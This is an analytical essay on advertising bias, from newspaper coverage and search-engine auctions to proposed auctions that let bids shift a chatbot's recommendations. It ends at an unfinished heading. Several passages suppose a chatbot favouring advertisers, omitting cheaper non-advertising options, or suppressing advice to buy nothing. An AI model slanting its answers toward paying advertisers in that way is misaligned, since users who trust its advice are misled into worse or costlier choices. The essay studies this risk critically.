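When an airline has a bad week, every newspaper will probably cover it more negatively than usual, and the airline may change its advertising at the same time. Focke and colleagues account for this by comparing articles about the same company in the same week in different newspapers. If the articles are milder in newspapers where the airline has recently advertised, the week's events don't explain the difference. A stricter version also allows for each newspaper's usual attitude to each company, so that only changes in advertising over time can produce a result. Advertisers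 still got more coverage and fewer negative words.

The effect on wording was small. When a company spent $100,000 on ads in a newspaper over four weeks, the share of negative words in the newspaper's articles about it fell by about 3%. An average article had 800 words, about 15 of them negative, so the drop was less than half a negative word per article. The number of articles rose by 11%.

Focke and colleagues also tested whether advertising came before the coverage or after it. Past advertising predicted milder articles, but milder articles did not predict more advertising, which is evidence against reverse causation. For the number of articles, the influence ran both ways, though more strongly from ads to articles. Some of the extra coverage that Gambaro and Puglisi measured in Italy could therefore have attracted ads rather than resulted from them.

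When a company's profits fell far short of analysts' forecasts, newspapers in which it had advertised used fewer negative words about it, but advertising made no significant difference to the tone when profits were far better than expected. The effect after bad news was no longer significant once Focke and colleagues allowed for each newspaper's usual attitude to each company. They attributed this loss of significance to the small number of articles in the test.

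Local newspapers softened their tone about twice as much as national ones. Of the four national newspapers, USA Today showed the largest effect and the New York Times a smaller one. The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post showed no significant effect on tone, although they too wrote more articles about companies that advertised with them. Paul Steiger, who ran the Journal for 16 years, recalled that advertisers sometimes threatened to leave over critical stories, and sometimes did. Focke and colleagues think that readers who want accuracy protect a newspaper from this pressure. They used the complexity of a newspaper's language as a rough measure of such readers, and estimated that the bias was about 60% smaller in the newspapers with the most complex language than in those with the simplest.

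### Stories that newspapers leave out

A newspaper could do more for an advertiser by not running a bad story at all. Focke and colleagues found no sign of this, since newspapers ran more articles about their advertisers even after bad news. But their main analysis includes only weeks in which a newspaper ran at least one article about the company, so it excludes any newspaper that ignored the bad news completely. Profit figures are also hard to hide, because companies publish them on a fixed schedule and investors wait for them.

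Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. They found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by carmakers that had advertised more regularly in their pages over the previous two years. The effect was especially strong for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a carmaker's reputation and which drivers most need to know about.

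Recalls also help researchers separate advertisers' influence from readers' interests. In a town full of Ford drivers, the local newspaper will probably carry a lot of Ford ads, and its readers will want to know about Ford recalls. Newspapers responding only to their readers would therefore write more about their advertisers' recalls. Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers wrote less about them, so readers' interests cannot explain the result. The ads also came before the recall, so coverage of that recall did not attract them. A carmaker might still have chosen to advertise in newspapers that had been less critical of it in the past.

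The bias was smaller where newspapers competed for readers, as the economic models predict. It was larger where online platforms competed with newspapers for ads, which suggests that a publisher short of advertising is easier to influence. Beattie and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that less coverage of recalls was associated with more fatal car accidents. A driver who never hears about faulty brakes may be harmed far more than an investor who loses a little by buying one average fund instead of another.

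Newspapers do publish some damaging stories about big advertisers. Reuter and Zitzewitz cite a 2004 study by Gregory Miller of companies that American regulators had found guilty of accounting fraud. The press was no less likely to break the story when the company belonged to one of the 15 industries that advertise most. However, Miller knew only how much each industry advertised, not which companies advertised in which newspapers, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

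### When the advertiser is the government

In Petrova's data, advertising helped American newspapers become independent of political parties. Advertising can also reduce that independence when politicians control it. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) measured how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to government corruption between 1998 and 2007. Newspapers gave the scandals less space in months when they received more government advertising. When advertising was one standard deviation higher, coverage was lower by about a quarter of a front page a month.

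A newspaper that supports a president might both receive more government ads and cover fewer scandals. To allow for this, Di Tella and Franceschelli compared each newspaper's coverage at different times under the same president. They also adjusted for differences between scandals, since some deserve more space than others. More government advertising was still closely linked to less scandal coverage, but the direction of the effect is uncertain. Newspapers may have dropped stories to keep the ads, or the government may have withdrawn ads from newspapers that printed the stories. In the second case, the government was punishing honest coverage, but the link doesn't show whether the punishment changed what newspapers printed afterwards.

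### A conflict of interest that left no trace

Some publications have a financial reason to slant their coverage but do not seem to do so. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) examined film reviews in publications whose parent company also owned a film studio. For example, News Corp owned both the Wall Street Journal and 20th Century Fox, and Time Warner owned both Time magazine and Warner Bros. The conflict came from ownership rather than advertising, but the incentive was similar because a good review could earn the parent company money.

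A critic at the Journal might simply like the kind of film that Fox makes, so DellaVigna and Hermle compared reviews of Fox films with reviews of similar films from other studios, and News Corp's critics with critics elsewhere. They found no bias at either company. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, for every 13 films. They also found no systematic sign that the publications avoided reviewing their own studio's bad films.

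This is stronger evidence than a small study that finds no effect, but it may not carry over to advertising. Dozens of critics review the same film within days, and readers can see it for themselves, so a critic who praised a bad film would stand out. By contrast, few readers of a fund list can tell which fund almost made it, and most drivers will never know that their newspaper left out a recall.

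### Mostly omission and emphasis

In these studies, advertisers' money mainly affects what a publication includes and how harshly it describes bad news. None of the studies shows a publication printing a false statement for an advertiser, but the researchers counted recommendations, articles, scores and negative words, and did not check whether statements were true. The car scores come closest to a distorted fact, but they are the hardest result to interpret.

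The largest measured effects are on choices between similar options. Ads changed more than a fifth of the positive mentions in two of the fund magazines, but less than one negative word in an average newspaper article. An editor choosing ten funds from hundreds of decent ones can favour an advertiser while hardly harming the magazine's reputation, but has much less freedom when reporting a company's bad results, because everyone can see them.

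This may also explain why editors and economists describe the same newspapers differently. In surveys that Focke and colleagues cite, 70% to 90% of American newspaper editors said advertisers had pressured them, and the overwhelming majority said they did not give in. An editor could honestly say this and still run a newspaper whose articles about advertisers are very slightly milder.

Like the fund magazines, a chatbot that recommends a hotel or a laptop often has many reasonable options and room for only a few, so it could favour an advertiser without saying anything false.

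The publications with no measurable bias depended little on the advertisers in question, wrote about things that readers could easily check, or had readers who cared about accuracy. The result also depends on what the researchers measured. The Wall Street Journal showed no bias in its fund column, its film reviews or the tone of its company news, but it wrote more often about the companies that bought its ads.

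## Search engines: auctioned ads beside unpaid results

Search engines are the closest precedent for advertising in chatbots. They auction ads and show them next to unpaid results, which they promise are not for sale. Brin and Page, Google's founders, presented Google as a research prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). They predicted in the paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

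They gave three examples. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold companies the top places in its results, and after an uproar it stopped being a viable business. Google's prototype returned a study of how phone calls distract drivers for the search "cellular phone", a result that would be hard to justify to companies paying for phone ads. A major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that search, which it might not have needed if its homepage had appeared.

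OpenText's customers bought a better ranking, whereas the airline paid for an ad to get visitors that a good unpaid result would have brought it for free. That payment gave the search engine a reason to return worse results. Brin and Page thought the market would punish blatant sales like OpenText's but tolerate subtler bias, such as a small ranking boost for friendly companies, because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate.

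### How a search engine sells a slot

A travel agent can bid on the word "Hawaii" so that its ad may appear when someone searches for that word. The agent pays only when someone clicks the ad. From 1997 the company Overture charged each advertiser its own bid, which led to constant rebidding, as *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) explains. Suppose a page has two slots, and a click is worth $10, $4 and $2 to three advertisers. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, the $10 advertiser bids $2.02, the $4 advertiser responds with $2.03, and so on. Advertisers with the fastest software had an advantage.

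In 2002 Google introduced what economists call the generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on down the page. Over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005 came from auctions of this type.

Google also considers how likely people are to click. It multiplies each bid by a quality score, which was originally just the predicted click rate, and ranks the ads by the result. If one hotel bids $5 per click and 2% of users would click its ad, showing the ad to 100 users would earn Google up to $10. If another hotel bids $3 and 5% would click, Google would earn up to $15. The second hotel wins and pays the lowest price that keeps it ahead, which is $2 per click. So a company can't easily buy the top slot for an ad that few people would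 click, although a high click rate doesn't mean that the hotel is good.

With one slot, this is the second-price auction that Vickrey proposed, and honest bidding is best, but with several slots it often isn't. Edelman and colleagues give an example in which the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the next slot gets 199, with clicks again worth $10, $4 and $2 to the three advertisers. If everyone bids honestly, the top advertiser pays $4 a click and gains 200 × $6 = $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot and loses one click an hour, but it pays only $2 a click and gains 199 × $8 = $1,592 an hour.

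A truthful auction for several ad slots exists, but Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines avoided it because it is hard to explain to advertisers and would bring in less money from the same bids. The auction they use instead is not truthful, but this need not affect users. In one of the outcomes where bids can settle, it shows the ads in the same order and charges advertisers the same amounts as the truthful auction would. Neither auction has any rule about the unpaid results.

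### What one advertiser can threaten

Auctions can protect a search engine from the pressure that a large advertiser can put on a newspaper. Suppose three carmakers bid $5.00, $4.80 and $4.60 per click for a single slot. The top bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, $4.80. If that carmaker leaves in protest at an unflattering search result, the next one takes the slot and pays $4.60. The search engine loses 20 cents a click, or about 4% of the price.

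The newspaper that discovered faulty brakes stood to lose the full $300,000 that the carmaker spent on ads. At $4.80 a click, a carmaker with the same budget would buy 62,500 clicks from the search engine. If that carmaker left and the next carmaker's ad attracted as many clicks, the search engine would earn $0.20 less per click, a loss of only 62,500 × $0.20 = $12,500. Hiding the result to keep the advertiser would therefore lose the search engine money if the damage to its reputation with users cost it more than $12,500.

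Under the second-price rule, the search engine also gains little by favouring one advertiser. If it improves the unpaid results for the top bidder, so that a click is worth $5.50 to that carmaker instead of $5.00, the price stays at $4.80. Favouring one of the other two bidders can raise the price, but never above $5.00. The search engine can therefore earn at most another 20 cents a click by favouring a single bidder.

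This protection depends on having at least three bidders who value the slot about equally. With bids of $5.00, $4.80 and $1.00, the price would fall from $4.80 to $1.00 if either of the top two left. A search for a rare medicine or a particular airline's name may have only one or two serious bidders. Large advertisers that act together can also do more damage than one acting alone, because the price then falls to whatever the remaining bidders will pay.

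### What all the bidders want

Competition between bidders does not protect users from an interest all the bidders share. Every phone seller wants searchers to buy a phone. If the study of distracted drivers puts off one buyer in ten, a click becomes worth 10% less to each seller. Bids of $5.00, $4.80 and $4.60 fall to $4.50, $4.32 and $4.14, and the price, which is set by the second-highest bid, falls from $4.80 to $4.32. The search engine loses 48 cents a click by showing the study, more than twice the 20 cents it would lose if its top bidder left.

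This can happen without any advertiser complaining or making threats. Because the advertisers share an interest, they all bid less in the auction for ads beside the study, which lowers the price. A company that tests changes to its results by their effect on revenue might then remove the study without knowing why it lowered revenue. As with news that hurts a whole industry, rivalry between the advertisers doesn't prevent this, because even rivals all bid more for ads on a page that makes people buy.

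The search engine still has to weigh this gain against the users it may lose. At $4.32 a click, it needs 11% more clicks to earn what it earned at $4.80. If showing the study attracts enough users over time to raise clicks by more than 11%, the search engine earns more by showing it.

### Why a search engine might worsen its own results

Economists have modelled several ways a search engine could earn more from ads by making its unpaid results worse. Nobody buys an unpaid result in any of these models, so the search engine could still keep its promise that these results are not for sale.

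White (2013), in *Search Engines*, considers shops that reach customers through a search engine. A shop can only pay for ads out of its profits, so the search engine wants its advertisers to charge fairly high prices. But if prices are too high, people stop searching. In the model, the search engine's ideal number of competing advertisers is

n = 1 + (εm / εD)

where εm measures how strongly higher prices discourage people from searching, and εD how strongly they discourage people who have searched from buying.

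Suppose a pair of headphones costs a shop $60 and εD is 2, so a 1% price rise cuts purchases by about 2%. If prices had no effect on whether people search, the search engine would do best with a single advertiser, which would charge $120. If prices affected searching as strongly as buying, it would do best with two advertisers, and competition between them would lower the price to $80. If a third shop then appeared among the unpaid results, the same formula gives a price of $72, and each advertiser's profit per pair would fall from $20 to $12. The unpaid link helps the user but leaves the advertisers with less to spend on ads.

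In White's analysis, a search engine may still show such links, because good results also attract users. White finds that when a search engine improves its results by spending more money on them, quality and prices usually rise together, so some users can end up worse off. When it improves them by including more shops that don't pay, prices may well fall as quality rises, and everyone who searches then benefits.

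The search engine also competes for advertisers with the websites it links to. de Cornière and Taylor (2014), in *Integration and Search Engine Bias*, model a search engine that sends each user to one of two sites, both of which carry ads. An airline that can reach a user on one of these sites will pay less to reach the same user on the search page. In a simplified version of their example, the price of a search ad is

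price = 10 − γ · ( x · q₁ + (1 − x) · q₂ )

Here x is the share of users sent to site 1, q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of ads on the two sites, and γ is how well ads on those sites can replace search ads. Suppose γ is 1, site 1 has two ads, and site 2 has six. If the search engine splits its users equally between the sites, its ads sell for $6.00. If it sends 70% of them to site 1, the price rises to $6.80.

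Users also dislike ads, so they may benefit if the search engine sends more than half of them to site 1. If 60% would be best for users, sending 70% there is a bias of ten percentage points. The bias disappears if the two sites are alike or if advertisers don't see the two kinds of ads as substitutes. Whether advertisers see them as substitutes is disputed. De Cornière and Taylor mention accusations that search engines favour Wikipedia because it carries no ads. Wikipedia is also useful, so a high ranking alone would not prove the accusation.

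*In Google We Trust?* (Burguet, Caminal and Ellman, 2013) adds that a search engine can make ads on other websites less effective by sending people to less suitable pages. Visitors spend less time on those pages and notice fewer ads, so companies have to rely more on search ads. In the paper's model, better targeting of ads on other websites makes this problem worse, because those ads then compete more strongly with search ads.

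Their model also shows how an auction with honest bids can lead users to the wrong product. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller very well and earn $10 from each visitor the search engine sends them. Two others suit the traveller less well but earn $16. Competition drives the bids up to these amounts. If the search engine halves the less suitable hotels' bids to $8 when ranking them, a suitable hotel wins and pays $10. If it counts the bids in full, a less suitable hotel wins and pays $16. In both cases, no hotel needs to misreport what a visitor is worth to it. The search engine earns $6 more by giving less weight to suitability, and only the risk of losing users deters it.

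These two distortions partly replace each other. Burguet and colleagues find that when the best product for users differs more from the most profitable product for sellers, the sponsored results get worse but the unpaid ones get better.

A chatbot that sells ads under its answers would have similar incentives. Even if nobody paid it to, it could leave out a cheap shop that doesn't advertise, or recommend reading that keeps people away from other companies' ads.

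### Favouring its own services

The best-known studies of bias in unpaid results look at whether search engines favour their own services. Google, for example, owns a map service and the video site YouTube, and could rank them above better alternatives. *Measuring Bias in "Organic" Web Search* (Edelman and Lockwood, 2011) compared several search engines' results for the same searches. ("Organic" is the industry's word for unpaid.) Each search engine linked to its own services more often than other search engines linked to them. Google linked to Google's services more than three times as often as other search engines did, even excluding the boxes of maps, images and videos.

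The comparison has no neutral baseline. If Yahoo plays down Google's services to promote its own, Google will seem to favour itself even if it ranks every page fairly. A search engine's users may also like its other services more than the average person does. De Cornière and Taylor report that Joshua Wright repeated the study with more search terms and argued that any bias was too small to raise plausible competition concerns. They also report that the US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2013 that Google had changed its algorithm in ways that favoured its own content, but that the changes probably improved the service for users. The agency took no action, though the European Commission was more concerned.

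In de Cornière and Taylor's model, users can gain or lose when a search engine owns a site. A search engine that buys one of two identical sites sends too many people to it. But it also shows fewer ads on that site, because those ads compete with its own search ads. If the search engine was steering people away from the site before, buying it can make the results less biased.

A search engine's bias toward its owner's content is a different problem from advertisers' influence. A white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) defines this own-content bias as applying only to unpaid results, not to the ads around them. YouTube, for example, can benefit from Google's ranking without buying an ad. A chatbot company that sells other products could favour them in the same way.

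### Where the ads sit

A search engine can also raise its income by changing where ads appear and how easily users can recognise them. Edelman and colleagues wrote in 2006 that ads were clearly distinguishable from the real results. In 2013 White still described a typical page as having unpaid links on the left and ads on the right, although ICLE's paper also mentions ads above and below the results.

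Small changes to this boundary can be worth a lot of money because people click mostly on unpaid links. De Cornière and Taylor cite an industry study which found that ads received 6% of clicks on Google and Bing. At that rate, a redesign that moved 6 in every 100 clicks from unpaid links to ads would double paid clicks without changing any page's ranking. They also cite Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai, who used changes in the layout of Google's results to show that fairly minor design changes can greatly affect which sites people visit.

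All the advertisers on the page may welcome such a redesign, but none of them has to ask for it, because the search engine earns money from each extra click. A label protects users only if they notice it, and the search engine, which designs the label, earns more when they don't.

### The American case against Google

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had broken US competition law by using exclusive distribution agreements to maintain monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results (summarised in U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Under these agreements, Google paid companies such as Apple a share of its ad revenue.

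The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* also quotes the judge's finding that Google had profitably raised the price of its text ads "substantially above the competitive level". The Current, a trade publication, reported the finding that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction "noise".

An auctioneer can raise prices without anyone changing a bid. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, agreed in testimony that a monopolist could influence an auction's result by changing its algorithm, according to trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice. In the earlier example of two hotels, the winner paid $2 a click because the search engine multiplied its rival's $5 bid by a click rate of 2%. If the search engine chose to use 2.5% instead, the winner would pay $2.50, and neither hotel could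 see why.

The findings on quality that the Justice Department quotes from the ruling are about the ads Google sells. Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and it stopped letting them opt out of having their ads matched to related searches. These findings show that Google used its power against advertisers. They don't show that advertisers used their money to change the unpaid results, a question the court did not need to decide because its ruling rested on the distribution agreements.

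The pricing findings support the argument that no single advertiser has much power over a large search engine. If Google can raise prices well above the competitive level and still make more money, its advertisers evidently have few good alternatives, so they are in no position to demand a better ranking. But a company that can quietly change its auction to earn more may also be able to change its results. A smaller chatbot company looking for its first large advertisers would have less power over them, so it would be more exposed to the pressure newspapers have faced.

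Both sides appealed after the trial court set out remedies in September 2025. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing its search ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October 2026, Google asked the court to overturn the finding, arguing that it had competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

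## What a truthful auction guarantees and what it leaves open

A search engine's auction decides which ads appear and what they cost, but it doesn't govern the unpaid results. Researchers have proposed auctions for chatbots in which bids change the answer itself, and they usually prove that these auctions are truthful. Truthful bids show the platform how much advertisers value a change to the answer, which it needs to know to weigh their interests against the user's. But truthfulness doesn't protect the user, because a truthful auction can still sell the recommendation itself, as the second-price auction for the flight advice did.

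### Which rules can be truthful

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out which allocation rules are compatible with honest bidding. The seller has one object and may award it partly by chance, so each bid gives the bidder a probability of winning. A payment rule can make honest bidding the best strategy if and only if a higher bid never lowers the bidder's expected chance of winning.

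A chatbot platform can auction the recommendation itself. Suppose the model recommends Flight B in 20% of replies without ads, and the platform announces that it will recommend Flight B every time if the airline bids at least $1 per recommendation. Raising the bid never lowers the airline's chance of being recommended, so the rule passes the test. The auction is truthful if an airline that bids at least $1 pays 80 cents per reply, which is $1 for each of the 0.8 extra recommendations. An airline that values a recommendation at $2 then gains 0.8 × $2 − $0.80 = $0.80 per reply by bidding honestly, and no other bid gains it more. An airline that values a recommendation at 50 cents also bids honestly, because bidding $1 would mean paying 80 cents for extra recommendations worth 40 cents to it.

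The test does rule out, for example, a platform that distrusts big spenders and recommends Flight B half the time for bids between $1 and $2, but only 20% of the time for higher bids. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 45 cents to an airline that values a recommendation at $1.50 and 90 cents to one that values it at $3. Any price the $1.50 airline would pay for them is low enough to tempt the $3 airline to understate its value, so no payment rule can get both to bid truthfully.

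An auction rule that ignores bids is also truthful. Truthful auctions therefore range from those in which bids have no effect on the chatbot's answer to those in which bids determine it entirely.

Myerson also proved that the seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the object in each situation and on how much each bidder would gain if it had the lowest possible value. So apart from charging a fee to take part, a platform with a truthful auction can earn more only by changing the allocation, which here means changing what the answer recommends. The platform earns money from how strongly the answer responds to bids, so it can't charge for bias that an advertiser would get anyway. If the model recommended Flight B whatever the airline bid, the airline would bid zero.

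Advertisers in a chatbot may care about every word of a reply, so their preferences are more complicated than those of bidders who want one object. The economist Jean-Charles Rochet extended the test to such preferences in 1987, and Soumalias and colleagues use that extension. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues prove a similar result for advertisers that never put a value on any text. The result requires only that a higher payment always brings the text closer to what the advertiser prefers, and that an advertiser's ranking of its possible bids, based on the resulting text, doesn't depend on what others bid. The paper's auction produces ad copy for a space already reserved for advertising, so there is no chatbot answer for the ads to bias.

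### Weighing bids against the no-ad answer

To protect the answer, most designers put it into the goal that the allocation rule pursues. The usual objective is

Σ P(y) · v(y) − β · D(P‖Q)

As before, D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence between the replies with ads (P) and without them (Q). The new terms are v(y), the total value of reply y to all the advertisers, and the quality weight β, which sets how heavily that divergence counts. Soumalias and colleagues adapted this formula from the way companies train chatbots on human ratings, replacing the ratings with advertisers' values.

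The best distribution has a simple form:

P*(y) = Q(y) · exp( v(y) / β ) / Z

Each reply's no-ad probability is multiplied by exp(value/β), then divided by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

A short calculation shows why nothing else does better. Rearranging the formula gives v(y) = β · ln( P*(y)/Q(y) ) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes the terms in Q cancel, which leaves

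β · ln Z − β · D(P‖P*)

The platform's choice of P does not affect β · ln Z. The divergence is zero when P equals P* and positive otherwise, so every other choice scores lower than P*.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Without ads, the model recommends Flight A in 80% of replies and Flight B in 20%. Flight B's airline values a recommendation at $2, Flight A's airline doesn't bid, and β is 1.

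The formula multiplies Flight B's probability by exp(2), or 7.39, which gives 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.478. Flight A's value stays at 0.8. Rescaling the two values to sum to 1 gives Flight B a probability of 1.478/2.278, or 65%. With β at 4, the multiplier is exp(0.5), or 1.65, and Flight B's probability rises only from 20% to 29%.

The truthful payment charges for each bit of added probability at the lowest bid that would have bought it. With β at 1, it adds up like this:

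| Part of the bid | Flight B's chance | Charge per reply |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $0.50 | 20.0% to 29.2% | 2.4 cents |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | 29.2% to 40.5% | 8.5 cents |
| $1.00 to $1.50 | 40.5% to 52.8% | 15.5 cents |
| $1.50 to $2.00 | 52.8% to 64.9% | 21.0 cents |

The total payment is 47 cents each time a user asks the question, averaged over the possible replies. If the airline bid $1.50 instead, it would save 21 cents but lose recommendations worth 24 cents. If it bid $2.50, it would pay another 23 cents for recommendations worth 21 cents. With β at 4, the same method gives a payment of 10 cents.

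### Paying for the bias

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, also gives the 47 cents. It charges each bidder for the loss its participation causes to everyone else whose interests the auction counts. In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner of an ad box pays $3 because a rival that valued the box at $3 goes without it.

Flight B's airline has no rival bidder. The only other thing in the objective is the penalty for departing from the no-ad answer, which is zero if the airline stays away and β · D(P‖Q) if it bids. The airline therefore pays

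payment = β · D(P‖Q)

With β at 1, the divergence between 65–35 and 20–80 is 0.474, which gives 47 cents. With β at 4, the divergence is 0.024, and multiplying it by four gives 10 cents. The payment rule of Soumalias and colleagues also reduces to this formula when there is one advertiser. They don't use VCG because it guarantees honesty only if the platform finds the exact best distribution, which is impractical with so many possible replies.

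The auction charges advertisers for biasing the answer, and charges more for larger shifts, but the platform receives the money. In the flight example, a user who follows the sponsored advice pays $180 more for Flight B than Flight A would have cost, and gets none of the 47 cents. An ordinary fine discourages whoever causes the damage, but this payment rewards the platform, which decides how far bids can move the answer and earns nothing if they don't move it.

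### When both sellers want a sale

Competition between advertisers makes this worse if they all want the user to buy something. Suppose a user asks whether to replace an ageing laptop. Without ads, the model recommends buying nothing in 50% of replies, laptop A in 30% and laptop B in 20%. Each seller values a recommendation at $2, and β is again 1.

| | No ads | Only B's seller bids | Both bid |
|---|---|---|---|
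| Buy nothing | 50% | 22% | 12% |
| Buy laptop A | 30% | 13% | 53% |
| Buy laptop B | 20% | 65% | 35% |
| KL divergence from the no-ad answer | 0 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Platform's income per reply | $0 | $0.47 | $0.79 |

When both sellers bid, the formula multiplies both their probabilities by 7.39, so laptop A stays ahead of laptop B by 3 to 2. Someone who compared only how often the chatbot recommended each brand would find no bias, even though the reply that no one pays for has lost three quarters of its probability.

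The second bid also lowers the KL divergence, because it restores the balance between the two laptops. A platform that monitored only this number would record an improvement even though "buy nothing" fell from 22% to 12%. The search engine had the same problem with the study of distracted drivers.

The sellers hardly benefit. Under VCG payments, A's seller pays 45 cents per reply and B's pays 34 cents, since each now also pays for the recommendations it takes from the other. This leaves A's seller with 61 cents, compared with 60 if the chatbot had carried no ads, and B's seller with 36 cents, compared with 40. Both still do best by taking part, because a seller that stayed out while its rival bid would be left with much less. The auction is truthful, but its main effects are to pay the platform 79 cents and to suppress the advice to keep the old laptop.

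### Counting the user's loss

A designer could reply that this objective should also count the user's loss. The platform would subtract that loss from the advertiser's value and multiply each reply's probability by exp((value − loss)/β). The auction stays truthful because the advertiser's bid doesn't affect the loss.

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for advertising in general. A VCG auction that counts only value to the bidders can do unlimited harm, because the highest bidder wins however much its ad hurts other people. The paper proves that a penalty exactly equal to this harm solves the problem. A bidder that must pay for the harm whenever it wins lowers its honest bid by that amount, so the ad that does the most good overall wins.

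The remedy is only as good as the estimate of harm. In the flight example with β at 1, Flight B's chance depends on the platform's estimate as follows:

| Estimated loss to a user who hears "book Flight B" | Flight B's chance |
|---|---|
| $0 | 65% |
| $0.50 | 53% |
| $2 | 20% |
| $3 | 8% |
| $180 | practically 0% |

The auction is equally truthful in every row. If the flights are otherwise alike, the correct figure is $180, and using it would make the answer better than the no-ad answer, which recommends the expensive flight one time in five.

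Platforms have no easy way to find the correct figure. Parker and colleagues note that people often can't judge the value of information before they have read it, and sometimes can't afterwards either. A platform can observe clicks and whether users come back, and the loss it can measure most easily is its own loss of customers. But a traveller who overpays by $180 and never finds out will probably keep using the chatbot, so the platform would record no loss.

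Auditing a sample of ads after they have run may not be enough to stop harmful ads without also stopping good ones. In an example from *Audited Auctions*, a small firm gains 1 from an ad that benefits others by 1, and a large firm gains 2 from an ad that harms others by 3. The platform audits one ad in ten and, because its audits are imperfect, penalises 40% of the good ads it examines and 50% of the harmful ones. The small firm stops advertising once the penalty exceeds 25, but the large firm continues until it reaches 40.

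Designers of auctions for generated text mostly use distance from the no-ad answer instead of measuring harm directly. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reference model "optimizes user experience", so it treats any departure from that model as worse for the user. This is a reasonable starting point, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much the departure harms the user. A shift from 20% to 65% costs the airline 47 cents whether Flight B is $5 or $180 more expensive than Flight A. *LLM-Auction* (2025), which also penalises distance from the original model, concedes that its treatment of the user is too coarse for settings where ads may affect accuracy, bias or trust.

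### Raising the quality weight

The platform could instead keep the simple penalty and make it larger. In the flight example, this works as intended:

| β | Flight B's chance | Payment per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | $0.63 |
| 1 | 65% | $0.47 |
| 2 | 40% | $0.22 |
| 4 | 29% | $0.10 |
| 10 | 23% | $0.03 |

To keep Flight B's chance within one percentage point of what it would be without ads, β would have to be about 33, and the airline would then pay about 1 cent. A platform can make the bias as small as it likes, but in this example it would give up nearly all the revenue, and the auction's properties don't determine how much bias it should accept.

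A given quality weight β also protects users less when advertisers have more to gain. At β = 4, an advertiser that values a recommendation at $2 raises its chance of being recommended from 20% to 29%, while one that values it at $20 raises its chance from 20% to 97%. A weight tested on restaurant questions could therefore give almost no protection on mortgage questions, where one new customer may be worth hundreds of dollars to a lender.

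The formula is much better at keeping out products the model would hardly ever have mentioned. With β at 1 and a value of $2, a brand with a 0.1% chance of being mentioned without ads rises only to 0.7%, while one with a 50% chance rises to 88%. Bids have the most effect where the model already rates the product as a reasonable choice, much as ads did in the fund magazines.

To choose β well, a platform needs to know how much harm, in dollars, a given shift does to its users, even though the penalty was supposed to make measuring that harm unnecessary.

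### Setting a minimum bid

A reserve price is a minimum bid, below which the platform shows no ad. Sellers normally use reserve prices to raise revenue when there are few bidders. Soumalias and colleagues argue that their design has less need for one because advertisers already compete with the reference model. In the worked example, the airline pays 47 cents even though no other advertiser is bidding.

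Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, use a reserve price to protect the answer. They assign a value to the ad-free text that an ad would compete with, and divide it by a score for how relevant the ad is to the question:

reserve price = value of the ad-free text / relevance of the ad

An advertiser therefore has to bid more to place a less relevant ad. One test question asks what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The formula values the ad-free text at about 1.67. The airline SunWing has a relevance of 0.62, which gives it a reserve, or minimum bid, of 2.7. It bids 3, so it qualifies. NovaSkin, a skincare brand with a relevance of 0.49, has a reserve of 3.4 and bids only 2, so the auction excludes it. In an earlier design without these reserves, NovaSkin had appeared in the middle of the travel advice.

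NovaSkin could still get in by bidding 3.5. A reserve price excludes advertisers that won't pay enough, and a company with a harmful product may be willing to pay a lot. The result also depends on the value that Han and Dai chose for the ad-free reply. If they had halved it, NovaSkin's reserve would have been 1.7 and its bid of 2 would have been enough. Han and Dai say that platforms should eventually learn this value from how users behave. They measure the quality of a reply by its similarity to the ad-free reply, and leave measures such as factual accuracy to future work.

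Their screen produced better replies than the earlier design, but the three-sentence replies still contained about two ads on average. The auction is truthful, and each ad that appeared had cleared its reserve. To decide whether a traveller would accept two ads in three sentences, the designers had to judge the value of the ad-free text before the auction began.

### Whether the platform follows its own rule

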